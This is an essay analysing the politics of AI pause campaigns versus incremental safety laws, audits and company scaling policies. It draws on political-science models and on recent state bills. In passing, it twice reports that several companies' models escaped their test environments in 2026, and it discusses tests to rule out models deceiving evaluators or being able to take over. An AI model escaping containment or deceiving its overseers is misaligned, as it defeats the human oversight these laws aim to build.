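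In an earlier essay, *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht argued that few people outside a small expert audience know the arguments for AI safety, so a protest may be the first thing others learn about the subject. Opponents can then blame uninvolved researchers for the protesters' worst moments. Leicht interprets the research on radical flanks as showing that they help moderates when the public sees the two groups as clearly distinct. He doubts that AI safety groups can keep that distinction clear, because the same funders may well support both wings.

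Leicht's example is a 2025 vote in which 99 senators struck down a proposed federal ban on state AI laws. He believes opposition to the ban carried weight because it looked like a genuine popular revolt, led by figures such as Steve Bannon. If safety funders had spent the previous months building a movement on the populist right, he argues, supporters of the ban could have dismissed the calls to Congress as manufactured. Leicht admits in a footnote that PauseAI did campaign against the ban, but he thinks its part was too small for anyone to use it to discredit the other opponents. The episode therefore supports his fear only through a guess about what might have happened. Pause campaigners and moderates both opposed the ban, and it was defeated.

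### Leicht's alternative

Leicht would rather build up regulation in three steps:

1. Governments require transparency, safety reporting and protection for whistleblowers, and hire people who can make use of the information.
2. They help to create a closely supervised market of third-party evaluators, who check whether developers keep their promises.
3. They pass narrow laws to fix whatever problems the evaluators find.

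He thinks this could take anywhere from months to years, and that the greatest threat to it is a fight over AI in a presidential primary, where nobody will judge an audit law on its technical merits. His plan also has political drawbacks. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* cites his support for a federal bill that would start to build the government's capacity but also override state laws on the development of AI models for three years.

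*Contra Leicht on AI pauses* asks what happens if transparency and audits reveal that a model is too dangerous. Leicht's third step leaves room for a strong response but does not specify one. Someone who already believes only a global pause can make the risk acceptable has no reason to spend years finding out whether models are too dangerous. The reply says three years have already been wasted on weak requests. To someone with that view, Leicht has shown at most that a pause campaign endangers laws of little value.

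### Pressure to look safe

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, made a different objection in the 2023 debate on pausing AI. He favored a conditional pause, triggered by tests of a model's risk, but opposed stirring up public pressure for a pause. He thought a company under such pressure does the safety work that looks good to the public, which is often not the work that reduces the danger. At worst, he wrote, compliance and public relations departments could replace safety teams.

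Governments could make the same mistake. Shah's examples from environmental policy included bans on plastic straws and opposition to nuclear power. For AI, he imagined the public turning against reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains models on people's ratings of their answers. Lawmakers might then restrict it so heavily that developers switched to AI systems that improve themselves, which he expected to be much worse. He also feared deadlock, since Congress can sometimes act on an issue that gets little attention but then fail to act once it becomes controversial.

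On this account, a pause campaign might help pass a safety law but also make that law worse. The argument counts against any mass campaign, though, including one for audits. A good audit also addresses the problem Shah describes, because an evaluator with access to a company's models is harder to impress than the public. Shah said that pressure creates extra political will, which he called a huge advantage, and he was unsure how large most of the disadvantages were. He reached his conclusion because he believed that the best work on making AI safe happens inside the leading companies, one of which employs him. Readers with a lower opinion of that work will be less concerned that pressure could distort it.

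Shah accepted Elmore's point that outside pressure has strengthened insiders in other movements, but thought this works only where the right policy is fairly clear. He was baffled that pause advocates insisted on a blanket ban when a conditional pause should get "way more support." David Manheim answered that nobody can yet write a clear test for when a model is too dangerous, so a simple cutoff is needed until a regulator exists. If Shah is right about support, some of the harm that critics blame on pause campaigns comes from demanding a blanket ban instead of a conditional pause.

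### Restricting AI without calling it a pause

Clare (2023), in *Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics*, suggested that pause advocates learn from people who oppose new housing. These opponents ask for houses that are affordable, attractive and bird-friendly, and rarely say they are against houses altogether. If builders can't meet those terms, nothing gets built. The Campaign to Protect Rural England helped to shape a planning system in the 1940s that grants builders permission infrequently and often with onerous conditions. Clare wanted AI companies to face similar demands, including independent audits, ethics reviews, public risk reports and compensation for workers who lose out. He thought this would be easier to pass than a pause and closer to the safe progress that most safety advocates want.

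Several readers doubted the analogy. Campaigners against genetically modified crops and nuclear energy had openly opposed the technology and often succeeded. Housing has little to do with geopolitics, and builders are much weaker than AI companies. One reader preferred a comparison with climate policy, and thought Extinction Rebellion's demand that Britain reach net zero emissions by 2025 had helped make a 2050 target mainstream. Another reader cited survey estimates that 51% of the public would support a pause on AI research and 25% would oppose it, while 70% wanted AI regulated much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates drugs and 21% did not. Regulation had more support than a pause, but almost as much opposition.

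Clare's approach could also harm milder rules in a way that an open campaign would not. The housing campaigners' demands worked partly because they hid how much building they would prevent. A lawmaker who suspects that an audit law is a pause in disguise has good reason to vote against it. Some people do recommend disguise. One reply to Levin proposed that loud campaigners draw attention while respectable staff in Congress make small requests that would sabotage AI "without looking so." A group that openly demands a pause at least makes it easier for another group to say, truthfully, that it wants only audits.

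### What could be checked

Researchers could test Levin's main claim by showing congressional aides the same audit bill with different backers, some of whom also want a pause. They could test Leicht's by checking whether lawmakers who condemned the data-center moratorium later supported binding safety rules more or less often than similar colleagues who kept quiet. Lobbyists' letters and hearing transcripts would show how often opponents of audit bills bring up a pause, but not whether doing so changed any votes. Shah's prediction is harder for outsiders to check because they would need to know what developers spend on safety research and on publicity before and after a protest.

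Counting votes cannot settle whether a diluted pause is worse than none, because that depends on how dangerous AI is and who would build it instead. The best strategy also depends on how much time is left. Levin conceded that if there is no time to build on small wins, advocates should take even a 2% chance at the policy they think would work. He made an exception of this kind for people who expected the decisive moment within about three years. In 2024 he recommended winning a little that year and a little more in 2026 to get what one wanted by 2029. Someone who still has 2029 in mind at the end of 2026 now falls roughly within his exception.

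## Whether milder rules lead to a pause or take its place

Levin advises winning a little at a time. For someone who wants a pause, this makes sense only if each small win makes the next one easier, as Levin thinks it does. Others fear that a small law will use up the public alarm that might have produced a large one. Many people on both sides would still prefer a transparency law to nothing, but they disagree about what a legislature will do after passing one.

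### What a small law leaves behind

Levin compares small wins to a ratchet, which turns one way and does not slip back. His example in 2024 was the reporting rule in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which made developers of the largest models tell the government about their training and safety tests. An office would now collect this information, learn to interpret it and explain it to the rest of the government. If Congress later wanted a stricter rule, it could expand an existing office and an existing legal power, which is easier than creating them. By then it would also seem normal for the government to have this information. Levin thought that advocates who asked only for their ideal policy would have achieved none of this.

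President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office. A president can cancel an executive order alone, but repealing a statute requires a vote of both houses of Congress, so Levin's argument is stronger for statutes than for the executive order he used as his example.

The AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up to test models at about the same time as the order, outlasted it and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested a new law could let the federal Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence decide when a pause in training is warranted. This appears from its name to be the same office, renamed again. A small testing body may therefore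 end up running a conditional pause, which is the kind of growth Levin had in mind, though Amodei's suggestion is far from becoming law.

MIRI's Peter Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, reaches a similar conclusion from a more radical starting point. He wants governments to be able to halt AI development later, even if they see no reason to do so now, and he thinks slowing it down takes largely the same tools as halting it. Governments would need to know where the AI chips are, what developers are training and what the resulting models can do. He therefore recommends measures that cost fairly little today, such as tracking chips, requiring companies to report capabilities and incidents, and protecting whistleblowers. Governments could go further with audits, or with permanent inspectors inside AI companies, like those at nuclear plants.

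Some milder rules would not build that machinery. Barnett notes that a system based on legal liability, or on companies reporting results under their own safety frameworks, may not need close monitoring of training. A government that passed only rules of this kind would still lack most of what it needs to enforce a pause. California's transparency law is much closer to this kind of rule than to chip tracking, so Barnett's argument gives a pause advocate less reason to support it.

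### Putting a pause inside a milder rule

In 2023 some people hoped that responsible scaling policies, the company promises that Leahy and Alfour criticized, could combine a pause with a milder rule. Under such a policy, a company would have to stop if tests showed that a model had become too capable for its safeguards. Anthropic published the first one that September.

Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote in *We're Not Ready* (2023) that if it were up to him, the world would pause immediately. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president. But he saw little chance of a broad coalition for the pause he wanted, and he worried that campaigning for it might produce only a partial one. He thought people could accept that a company should stop if its model became too dangerous for its safeguards, even if they found the dangers far-fetched, expected developers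 to solve the problems in time, or cared more about keeping America's lead. Once they agreed that some condition would justify a pause, he argued, they could debate stricter ones.

Shah also favored a conditional pause and pointed out that such a pause does not require anyone to give up what they are already doing. He expected the will to pause to grow as evidence of danger accumulated, so a pause that began later might last longer. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, also from 2023, claimed more modestly that even early policies like Anthropic's raised the chance of a pause if safeguards fell behind. It treated these policies as an addition to regulation, which would still be necessary.

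The most complete plan came from Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped to draft the company's policy. Hubinger (2023), in *RSPs are pauses done right*, described a sequence that he hoped for but did not necessarily expect:

1. Companies promise to stop building more capable models when tests reveal certain abilities, and to resume only when they meet set safety targets.
2. Governments use these promises as the basis for binding law.
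3. Researchers learn to examine how a model works internally, well enough to rule out that it is deceiving them.
4. Governments make this examination compulsory for any model that might be able to take over, and companies that cannot pass it have to stop.

Hubinger assumed that success builds political capital, so early wins help with later ones. He also thought governments were good at dealing with a reckless minority once most of an industry had committed to a standard. He expected companies to agree more easily because the strictest terms applied only to future models, and people give up future profits more readily than present ones. He advised pause advocates to decide what would have to be true for a pause to end, and to campaign for these policies to include that condition. Even someone who wanted a permanent stop could do this by asking for a condition that was practically impossible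 to meet.

### What became of the scaling policies

The beginning of Hubinger's sequence happened faster than a skeptic might have expected. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) reports that 11 other companies had adopted similar frameworks by early 2026. By then, California, New York and the European Union had also started to require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic (2026) counts this among its policy's successes, and it is a clear case of a voluntary measure helping to shape a binding one.

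But only the framework became compulsory, not the promise to pause. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company originally wrote that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety procedures fell behind. Anthropic removed that commitment in version 3.0, in February 2026. California's law, then in force for less than two months, did nothing to prevent the change.

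The promise had already become weaker. Williams and Freund found that the 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. The second version allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of danger without equivalent protection. Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that people could easily have got the impression that the policy bound the company. A reader who returned to *RSPs are pauses done right* quoted him saying in an interview that a promise to pause regardless of what others did "was never the intent." Anyone who had supported these policies in the belief that they contained such a promise had supported something weaker.

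Anthropic's explanation matters for conditional pauses in general. The company had expected a model to cross a threshold clearly, which would help persuade governments and competitors to act, but its tests were ambiguous. Models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but these results did not show that it was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before they ended. The company also found that it could not implement the strictest safeguards alone, and that governments had moved slowly.

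Williams and Freund also point out that if crossing a threshold means expensive safeguards or a halt, a company has a reason not to admit that it has crossed one. A law with the same trigger would have the same weakness if developers judged their own models. A third-party evaluator could fix part of this, so a conditional pause may need an audit law to work. But no evaluator can give a clear answer if testing methods are not good enough.

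Nine months after Anthropic dropped the promise, Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks in the initial training of its latest model, from November to January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). But Johnson describes it as a delay in releasing the model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also outlined a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. He suggested blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capabilities without matching progress in safety.

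This is in effect a conditional pause, although Amodei calls pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable" in the same essay. A lawmaker who heard only that statement would not guess how much he and some pause advocates have in common. Supporters of the gradual approach can point out that a company that began with a private policy now asks for a law that could stop its own training. But Amodei wrote after a summer in which several companies' models had escaped their test environments, and weeks after an election marked by a backlash against AI. Those events may have influenced him more than three years of scaling policies did.

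### The fear that a weak standard will stick

Siméon Campos, who worked on AI standards in European and international bodies, expected governments to copy lax rules from AI companies' responsible scaling policies. In *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong*, Campos (2023) objected that these policies never specified how much risk was acceptable. Anthropic's policy described certain dangers as "unlikely," which could mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand. By comparison, US nuclear regulators require a reactor design to keep the expected rate of serious core damage below once in 10,000 years. Campos argued that without such figures, lawmakers cannot tell a strict policy from a lax one. Companies would push for the lax one, and lawmakers would probably accept it because it seemed to offer safety without slowing progress.

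Defenders of the policies described them as first versions that would become stricter. Campos asked for an example of any industry in which this had happened within five years. In aviation, it had happened over decades, after repeated crashes. He wanted companies to rename their policies "Voluntary Safety Commitments" and to state in each one that governments should not adopt it as public policy.

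He was right that governments would build on the companies' frameworks, and right to doubt that the promises would get stricter with time. It is less clear that these laws have ruled out stronger ones. One reply to Campos predicted that AI's growing economic importance would create frequent new chances to legislate. That has held up well, since Congress is still debating audits and bans after California and New York passed their laws. But these chances help pause advocates only if lawmakers are willing to go further than they did last time.

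Karnofsky had considered the same danger and thought the risk was fairly low. He expected lawmakers to treat industry standards as a minimum where voters strongly supported strict regulation. Where voters did not, he thought a conditional pause in those standards would be better than nothing. His argument works if public support for strict rules does not depend on whether companies have adopted mild ones. The case on Campos's side depends on visible but weak measures reducing the demand for strong ones. Researchers have tested this effect in other fields.

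### Gradual change and sudden change

Political scientists have two well-known accounts of how policy changes. One is incrementalism, which Charles Lindblom described in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959). He argued that officials cannot compare every possible policy against every goal, so they consider a few options that differ slightly from what they already do, try one, and correct it when problems appear. In a 1979 follow-up, he added that a quick series of small steps can change more than rare attempts at a big one.

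An incrementalist would expect a legislature that has required safety plans to debate audits next, and licensing once it has required audits. A pause would come after many such steps, if at all. On this view, a mild law helps lead to a pause because every later proposal builds on it.

Lindblom's defense of small steps depends on being able to correct mistakes. A government that sets a speed limit too high can count the accidents and lower the limit. People who think advanced AI could kill everyone do not expect a chance to correct that mistake, so they have a reason to reject his advice even if he described politics accurately.

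In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones described a different pattern, which they called punctuated equilibrium. For long periods, a small group of officials, companies and experts controls a subject, and policy hardly changes. Then the public image of the subject changes, other institutions take an interest, and policy can shift a great deal in a few years.

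Civilian nuclear power was one of their main examples. In the 1950s the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated it, under a friendly congressional committee. Critics later persuaded much of the public that it was dangerous, and they fought it in the courts, in state governments and in the commission's own licensing hearings. American utilities ordered no new reactors for decades after 1978. Rising costs and slower growth in electricity demand also contributed. Still, opponents of nuclear power found the licensing system its supporters had created very useful. A milder rule had helped bring about a near halt about 20 years later, though no one had planned it.

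If AI follows this pattern, how strict the first law is matters less than who gains a say over AI because of it. An agency that works closely with the companies might keep the subject out of public view for years. Public hearings and incident reports would give critics ways to draw attention to the dangers. When attention surges, lawmakers could go from a disclosure rule to a halt without passing a licensing law in between. The escaped models and the midterm backlash of 2026 look like the start of such a surge, but surges often fade before they produce a law.

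### What a lawmaker will accept after the first law

Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, built a model that makes the fear of substitution precise. An agenda setter decides which proposal comes to a vote, and voters can only accept it or keep what they have. For example, a school board might propose a budget knowing that the school will get a small fixed amount if voters reject it. Voters who dislike that fallback will approve a larger budget than they would have chosen themselves, and the board can get more when the fallback is worse.

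To apply this to AI, suppose that every policy has a stringency from 0 (no rule) to 10 (a complete stop). Suppose also that a bill passes only if one legislator in the middle votes for it. Her ideal is 4, which might be a serious audit law, and she votes for any bill at least as close to 4 as the law in force.

With no rule in place, the status quo is 4 points from her ideal. A bill at 8 is also 4 points away, so she will accept anything up to 8. If Congress then passes a transparency law at 3, the new status quo is only 1 point from her ideal, and she will reject any bill above 5. If a conditional pause belongs at 7, she would have voted for it before the transparency law but will vote against it afterwards. She is as worried about AI as before, but she has less to gain from changing the law.

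The strictest bill she will accept is twice her ideal minus the stringency of the law in force. Once a law at 3 is in force, this limit returns to 8 if her ideal rises to 5.5, and exceeds 8 if her ideal rises further.

| Stringency of the law in force | Her ideal | Strictest bill she accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no rule) | 4 | 8 |
| 1 | 4 | 7 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 8 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 |

A first law therefore lowers the limit by the law's own stringency, and her ideal has to rise by half that amount to make up for it. For someone who wants a pause, the best first law restricts developers very little but gives lawmakers a lot of new information about AI, and the worst is moderately strict and gives them none.

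Her ideal may rise because AI becomes more frightening, in which case it would have risen without the transparency law too. At an ideal of 5, she would accept a bill as strict as 10 if there were no rule, but only as strict as 7 if there were already a law at 3. To offset that difference, the mild law itself must raise her ideal by at least 1.5 points. Evidence that lawmakers want stricter rules after passing a mild one isn't enough, because it doesn't show how much of the change the law caused.

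The model makes the strong assumptions that somebody who wants a strict bill controls what comes to a vote and that other members can't freely amend it. A bad status quo helps a pause advocate only under those conditions. If members can amend the bill freely, they will bring it back to about 4 whether or not a transparency law exists, and a committee chair who prefers mild rules will never offer a bill at 8. A ballot initiative fits the model better. In California, citizens can write a measure that voters must accept or reject as it stands.

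If the first law expires after a few years, lawmakers will again compare a strict bill with no rule at all, which restores the original limit. Preemption can have the opposite effect by blocking stronger laws, as a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would have done to some state laws.

### How a law can change its own support

When living with a law changes the legislator's ideal policy, political scientists call the change "policy feedback." In *When Effect Becomes Cause*, Paul Pierson (1993) distinguished two ways this happens. A policy gives some people resources and reasons to defend it, and it changes how people understand the problem. In *How Policies Make Citizens*, Andrea Campbell (2003) studied Social Security, the American public pension. The program gave older people money, time and something to protect, and they became one of the most politically active groups in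 the country.

What lawmakers learn from an AI law could lead them to favor stricter or milder rules than before. Mandatory reports might reveal more incidents like those of the summer of 2026, and a legislator who reads them might decide that audits are not enough. Several years of uneventful reports might instead convince her that companies have the problem under control. If that lowered her ideal from 4 to 3.5, she would reject anything above 4 once a law at 3 was in place. A reporting law makes a pause more likely only if there is something alarming to report and companies report it honestly before it is too late to act.

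The people who gain from an audit law might also disappoint pause advocates. Such a law would create work for evaluators like METR, SecureBio and Accenture, which Johnson says already have employee-like access at Anthropic. Evaluators have good reason to defend audits and ask for deeper ones, but less obvious reason to want a pause, because a company that has stopped training new models has fewer models to audit. Some would still support a halt if they saw something frightening, and lawmakers would probably trust them more than campaigners. But they would lack the financial motive that leads a solar company to ask for stricter climate rules.

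### Experiments on small measures and large ones

David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein (2019), in *Nudging Out Support for a Carbon Tax*, tested whether an easy measure reduces support for a difficult one, a carbon tax. The easy measure was a nudge, a change that steers people's choices without forcing or charging them. Households would get renewable electricity unless they opted out. A government could adopt both policies, yet introducing the nudge reduced support for the tax across six experiments, including one with people involved in making policy.

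The researchers thought support for the tax fell because the nudge gave people false hope of solving the problem without much pain. When they told participants how little the nudge would achieve and made the tax seem less costly, support for the tax no longer fell, and the nudge remained as popular as before.

Voluntary commitments and disclosure rules resemble the nudge because they impose little burden and are easy to like, while a pause resembles the tax. The experiments therefore give some support to Campos's fear. They also suggest that advocates can counter this effect by saying openly that the mild rule is not enough. Karnofsky tried to do this in 2023 when he wrote that scaling policies could not replace regulation. Advocates who oversell a transparency law to get it passed are more likely to cause the problem Campos fears.

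But the participants were reacting to proposals they had just read about. They had not lived under the nudge for years, seen it fail or watched a new agency develop to run it, so the experiments measured the immediate loss of support but could not measure later feedback that might make up for it. A carbon tax also costs almost everyone money, whereas a pause on new models would take nothing visible from most voters at first, although investors and AI companies would feel the cost much sooner. If people prefer the nudge mainly because the tax would hurt them, a transparency law should reduce public support for a pause less than the nudge reduced support for the tax.

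Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz studied a situation closer to that of the scaling policies in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019). In experiments, they told voters, environmental activists and government officials about companies that had voluntarily agreed to limit their harm to the environment. Fairly modest programs made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

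The finding about activists and officials is the most worrying for pause advocates, because we might expect these people to recognize a weak promise. It also gives AI companies a reason to act together. The 12 companies with safety frameworks, or the six that signed the White House accord, should calm lawmakers more than Anthropic could alone. A developer that visibly refuses to join would weaken the effect.

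The study is about private rules replacing public ones, so it provides less evidence about whether one law replaces another. A government can enforce a law, unlike a promise, and an agency can ask for more powers. The AI record also only partly fits the study. Companies had been publishing scaling policies for about two years when California passed its transparency law, so the policies did not prevent legislation. They may have helped keep it modest, but nobody can observe what California would have passed without them.

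### Sequencing in climate policy

Climate policy can be studied over longer periods than an experiment can cover. In *Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency*, Michael Pahle, Dallas Burtraw and colleagues (2018) used Germany and California to examine how governments move from weak policies to strict ones. They looked at the barriers to stricter policies and whether earlier policies can remove them. These barriers include high costs, opposition from those who would lose, weak institutions and the fear that other countries will not do their share.

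Germany paid generous fixed prices for renewable electricity, which helped make solar panels cheaper and created companies that stood to gain from more climate policy. In 2002 California required utilities to get 20% of their electricity from renewable sources by 2017. By 2018 its legislature had raised the target to 60% for 2030. In both places the early policy made later policy cheaper and gave it more supporters.

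The barrier of weak institutions applies most clearly to AI. An agency that has learned to track chips and inspect training is better able to enforce a pause, as Barnett argues, and the same skills could help a government show other countries that it is keeping its side of a treaty. The cost barrier is harder to apply, because milder AI rules do not create a substitute for more capable AI, whereas subsidies made it cheaper to give up coal because something else could supply the electricity. Milder rules might lead to better safety methods, which would make a conditional pause shorter or unnecessary. Most people would consider that a success, though not someone who wants a permanent ban.

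Meanwhile, stopping will probably get harder. Like Dickens, Barnett expects AI companies to gain influence, and he also expects the economy to come to depend on their products. Policy did become stricter in Germany and California, which shows that sequencing can work, but two successes don't show how often a weak first policy stays weak.

California took 16 years to get from its first renewable target to the one it set in 2018. Governments may not have that long to develop the means to restrain AI. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the slowest of these rates, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 1,200 in four years, and inspectors would find a cluster of that size much harder to detect.

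## Whether industry fights milder rules as hard as a pause

An advocate who asks for an audit law instead of a pause usually expects less resistance. Much of that resistance comes from AI companies and their investors, who can pay for lobbyists and election campaigns. Asking for less improves the chance of success if they fight stricter proposals harder. But if they fight almost every rule equally hard, it helps little, and an advocate could ask for far more without meeting much more resistance.

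### Rising and flat resistance

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. It uses the same stringency scale as before, from 0 for no rule to 10 for a complete stop. Suppose that if resistance rises steeply, a bill's chance of passing starts at 90% and falls by 9 percentage points with each point of stringency. If resistance is nearly flat, the chance starts at only 30% but falls by 1 percentage point each time. Multiplying a bill's chance of passing by its stringency gives a rough measure of how much restraint an advocate can expect from asking for it.

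| Request | Stringency | Chance if resistance rises | Expected restraint | Chance if resistance is flat | Expected restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency law | 3 | 63% | 1.9 | 27% | 0.8 |
| Audit law | 4 | 54% | 2.2 | 26% | 1.0 |
| Conditional pause | 7 | 27% | 1.9 | 23% | 1.6 |
| Complete stop | 10 | 0% | 0 | 20% | 2.0 |

If industry fights stricter requests harder, the audit law is the best of these requests, and asking for a conditional pause instead halves the chance of getting anything. If industry fights every request equally hard, the same change lowers that chance by 3 percentage points, and the complete stop is the best request.

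The measure counts a pause as worth two and a half times as much as an audit law, a weighting that anyone who thinks a pause is harmful would reject. Voters and lawmakers also have their own doubts about a pause, so it could be much less likely to pass than an audit law even if companies fought both equally hard.

### The fight over SB 1047

People who believe that industry fights milder rules as hard as a pause usually point to California's Senate Bill 1047. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety plan and be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown," a phrase Digital Trends quotes from the bill in *California governor vetoes expansive AI safety bill*. The bill would also have required yearly outside audits, protected whistleblowers, barred releases that carried an unreasonable risk of catastrophic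 harm, and let the state's attorney general sue. In *Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi summed up most of the safeguards as having a policy, telling the state what it was, and following it.

OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. Some opponents warned startup founders that they could go to prison, because the bill made it perjury to lie in a safety certification. Several Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, also opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, and State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, made many of them in August 2024. He dropped a planned state agency and the perjury clause, limited the attorney general's power to sue before harm occurred, and replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take "reasonable care." Amodei then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed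 its costs, but OpenAI remained opposed.

The companies lost in the legislature, where the bill passed 32 to 1 in the Senate and 48 to 16 in the Assembly, according to Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047*. But they needed only Governor Gavin Newsom's support to stop the bill, and he vetoed it that September.

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill selected models by their cost and computing power. He wrote that smaller models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security." He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he opened his argument by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

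Some people in the AI safety movement took the veto of SB 1047 as proof that moderation had failed. They saw the bill as the kind of reasonable proposal their colleagues had always recommended, and the companies had fought it anyway. They argued that if the industry would not accept even this bill, it would never willingly accept a safety law worth having. They concluded that advocates gained nothing by making concessions and should campaign until a pause became a serious option.

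Opposition to one bill cannot show whether industry fights mild rules as hard as strict ones, because that requires comparing it with opposition to a milder or stricter bill. SB 1047 was also stricter than its supporters sometimes suggest. A company that wrote and followed a safety policy could still face a ban on releasing its model or a lawsuit from the state. Companies might have opposed those provisions but been willing to accept the rest.

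### What happened to the next three laws

In September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. It has no audits, no ban on risky releases and no shutdown requirement. Like SB 1047, it covers models based on the computing power used to train them, so Newsom's objection to that method did not stop him from signing a bill with lighter duties. Nate Soares's friend was probably right that a weaker SB 1047 might have become law.

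Lobbying had made SB 53 even milder. Amendments shortly before it passed cut its fines, narrowed its whistleblower protections and removed a requirement for third-party audits, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Anthropic, the only major AI company to support the bill publicly, spent $200,000 lobbying to influence it.

New York's legislature started from a stricter text. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which it passed in June 2025, required a yearly outside audit and barred developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. MultiState's *New York's AI safety bill faces uncertain fate* still described it as primarily a transparency bill. Of 79 letters to legislators about the bill, 73 supported it, and 84% of New Yorkers polled were in favor.

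Industry opponents of the RAISE Act focused on Governor Kathy Hochul, who had until the end of the year to sign or veto it. A group backed by Andreessen Horowitz spent more than $100,000 on digital ads and texted New Yorkers about lost jobs. Hochul then proposed replacing almost all of the bill's text with that of California's law, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). The sponsors won back a few points, and she signed the bill that December on condition that the legislature rewrite it.

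The changes show which parts of the law mattered most to those pressing for them. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the rewrite deleted the audit, the ban on unreasonably risky releases and the special protection for whistleblowers, and cut the maximum fines by 90%. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and gained an office with the power to write further rules, which California's law does not provide. But the San Francisco Public Press argues that the new wording largely turned early warnings into reports about harm that has already happened. Companies originally had to report any theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, but now must do so only if the theft leads to death or injury.

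Illinois put the audit requirement back in Senate Bill 315. The law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, makes large developers hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). The auditor checks only whether a company is following its own published framework, not whether the framework is good enough. The trade groups NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, while OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The House passed it unanimously and only five senators voted against it, according to the Daily Herald.

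| Bill | Yearly outside audit | Ban on unreasonably risky releases | Largest fine for a first violation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | Yes | Yes | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training | Vetoed |
| SB 53 (California, 2025) | No | No | $1 million | Law |
| RAISE Act as first passed (New York, 2025) | Yes | Yes | $10 million | Rewritten before it took effect |
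| RAISE Act as amended (New York, 2026) | No | No | $1 million | Law |
| SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) | Yes | No | $1 million | Law |

These cases suggest that frontier developers do not fight all rules equally. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, but IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for the RAISE Act when Hochul signed it. By then they knew that a milder version was coming. Their support for SB 315 is more surprising, because its audit is much like the one New York had just removed. Either the audit was never what these two companies minded most, or they minded it less by 2026. Neither of the two bills that banned risky releases survived in its original form, while all three laws without such a ban did.

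Trade groups and venture capital firms provide better evidence for the view that industry fights milder rules as hard as a pause. They campaigned against the RAISE Act and SB 315 even though neither bill threatened to halt AI development. They seem to resist mild bills almost as hard as strict ones, at least among the bills that legislatures have seriously considered. Nobody has yet seen how any part of the industry would respond to a pause that was likely to pass.

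### Why companies fight rules that cost little

The direct cost of the milder rules is small. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, estimated that safety testing would add about 0.1% to the cost of training a model. People at AI companies told him that most of the burden would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested 1% instead, or $10 million on a $1 billion training run.

Rohit Krishnan disputed this on his blog, Strange Loop Canon. He accepted 1% or 2% as an insider's estimate of the extra expense, but he thought it was wrong to treat the problem as an expense. He argued that everyone else has to coordinate with the evaluators, which limits how fast the whole organization can try out ideas. Alexander replied that he had already multiplied his figure by ten to allow for such friction, and that Krishnan was therefore counting it twice. Krishnan answered that Alexander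 was treating a limit on speed as a tax.

The disagreement is hard to settle without data from inside a company, and Alexander's figure comes from what a few employees told him. One commenter on Krishnan's blog wrote that the leading companies already did almost everything on Alexander's list voluntarily, including testing for dangerous abilities before release. If so, a law requiring these things would cost those companies very little extra. Auditing a company's own published framework should also slow researchers less than requiring a regulator to approve every training run.

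Compliance costs therefore don't explain why anyone would spend millions of dollars fighting such laws. One possible explanation is precedent. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the state assembly, told City & State that New York had shown that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety," as some in industry had claimed, but "merely a first step." A company that believes him has reason to fight a mild law almost as hard as a strict one, because it would fear the ratchet that Trevor Levin hopes for, in which mild rules lead to stricter ones.

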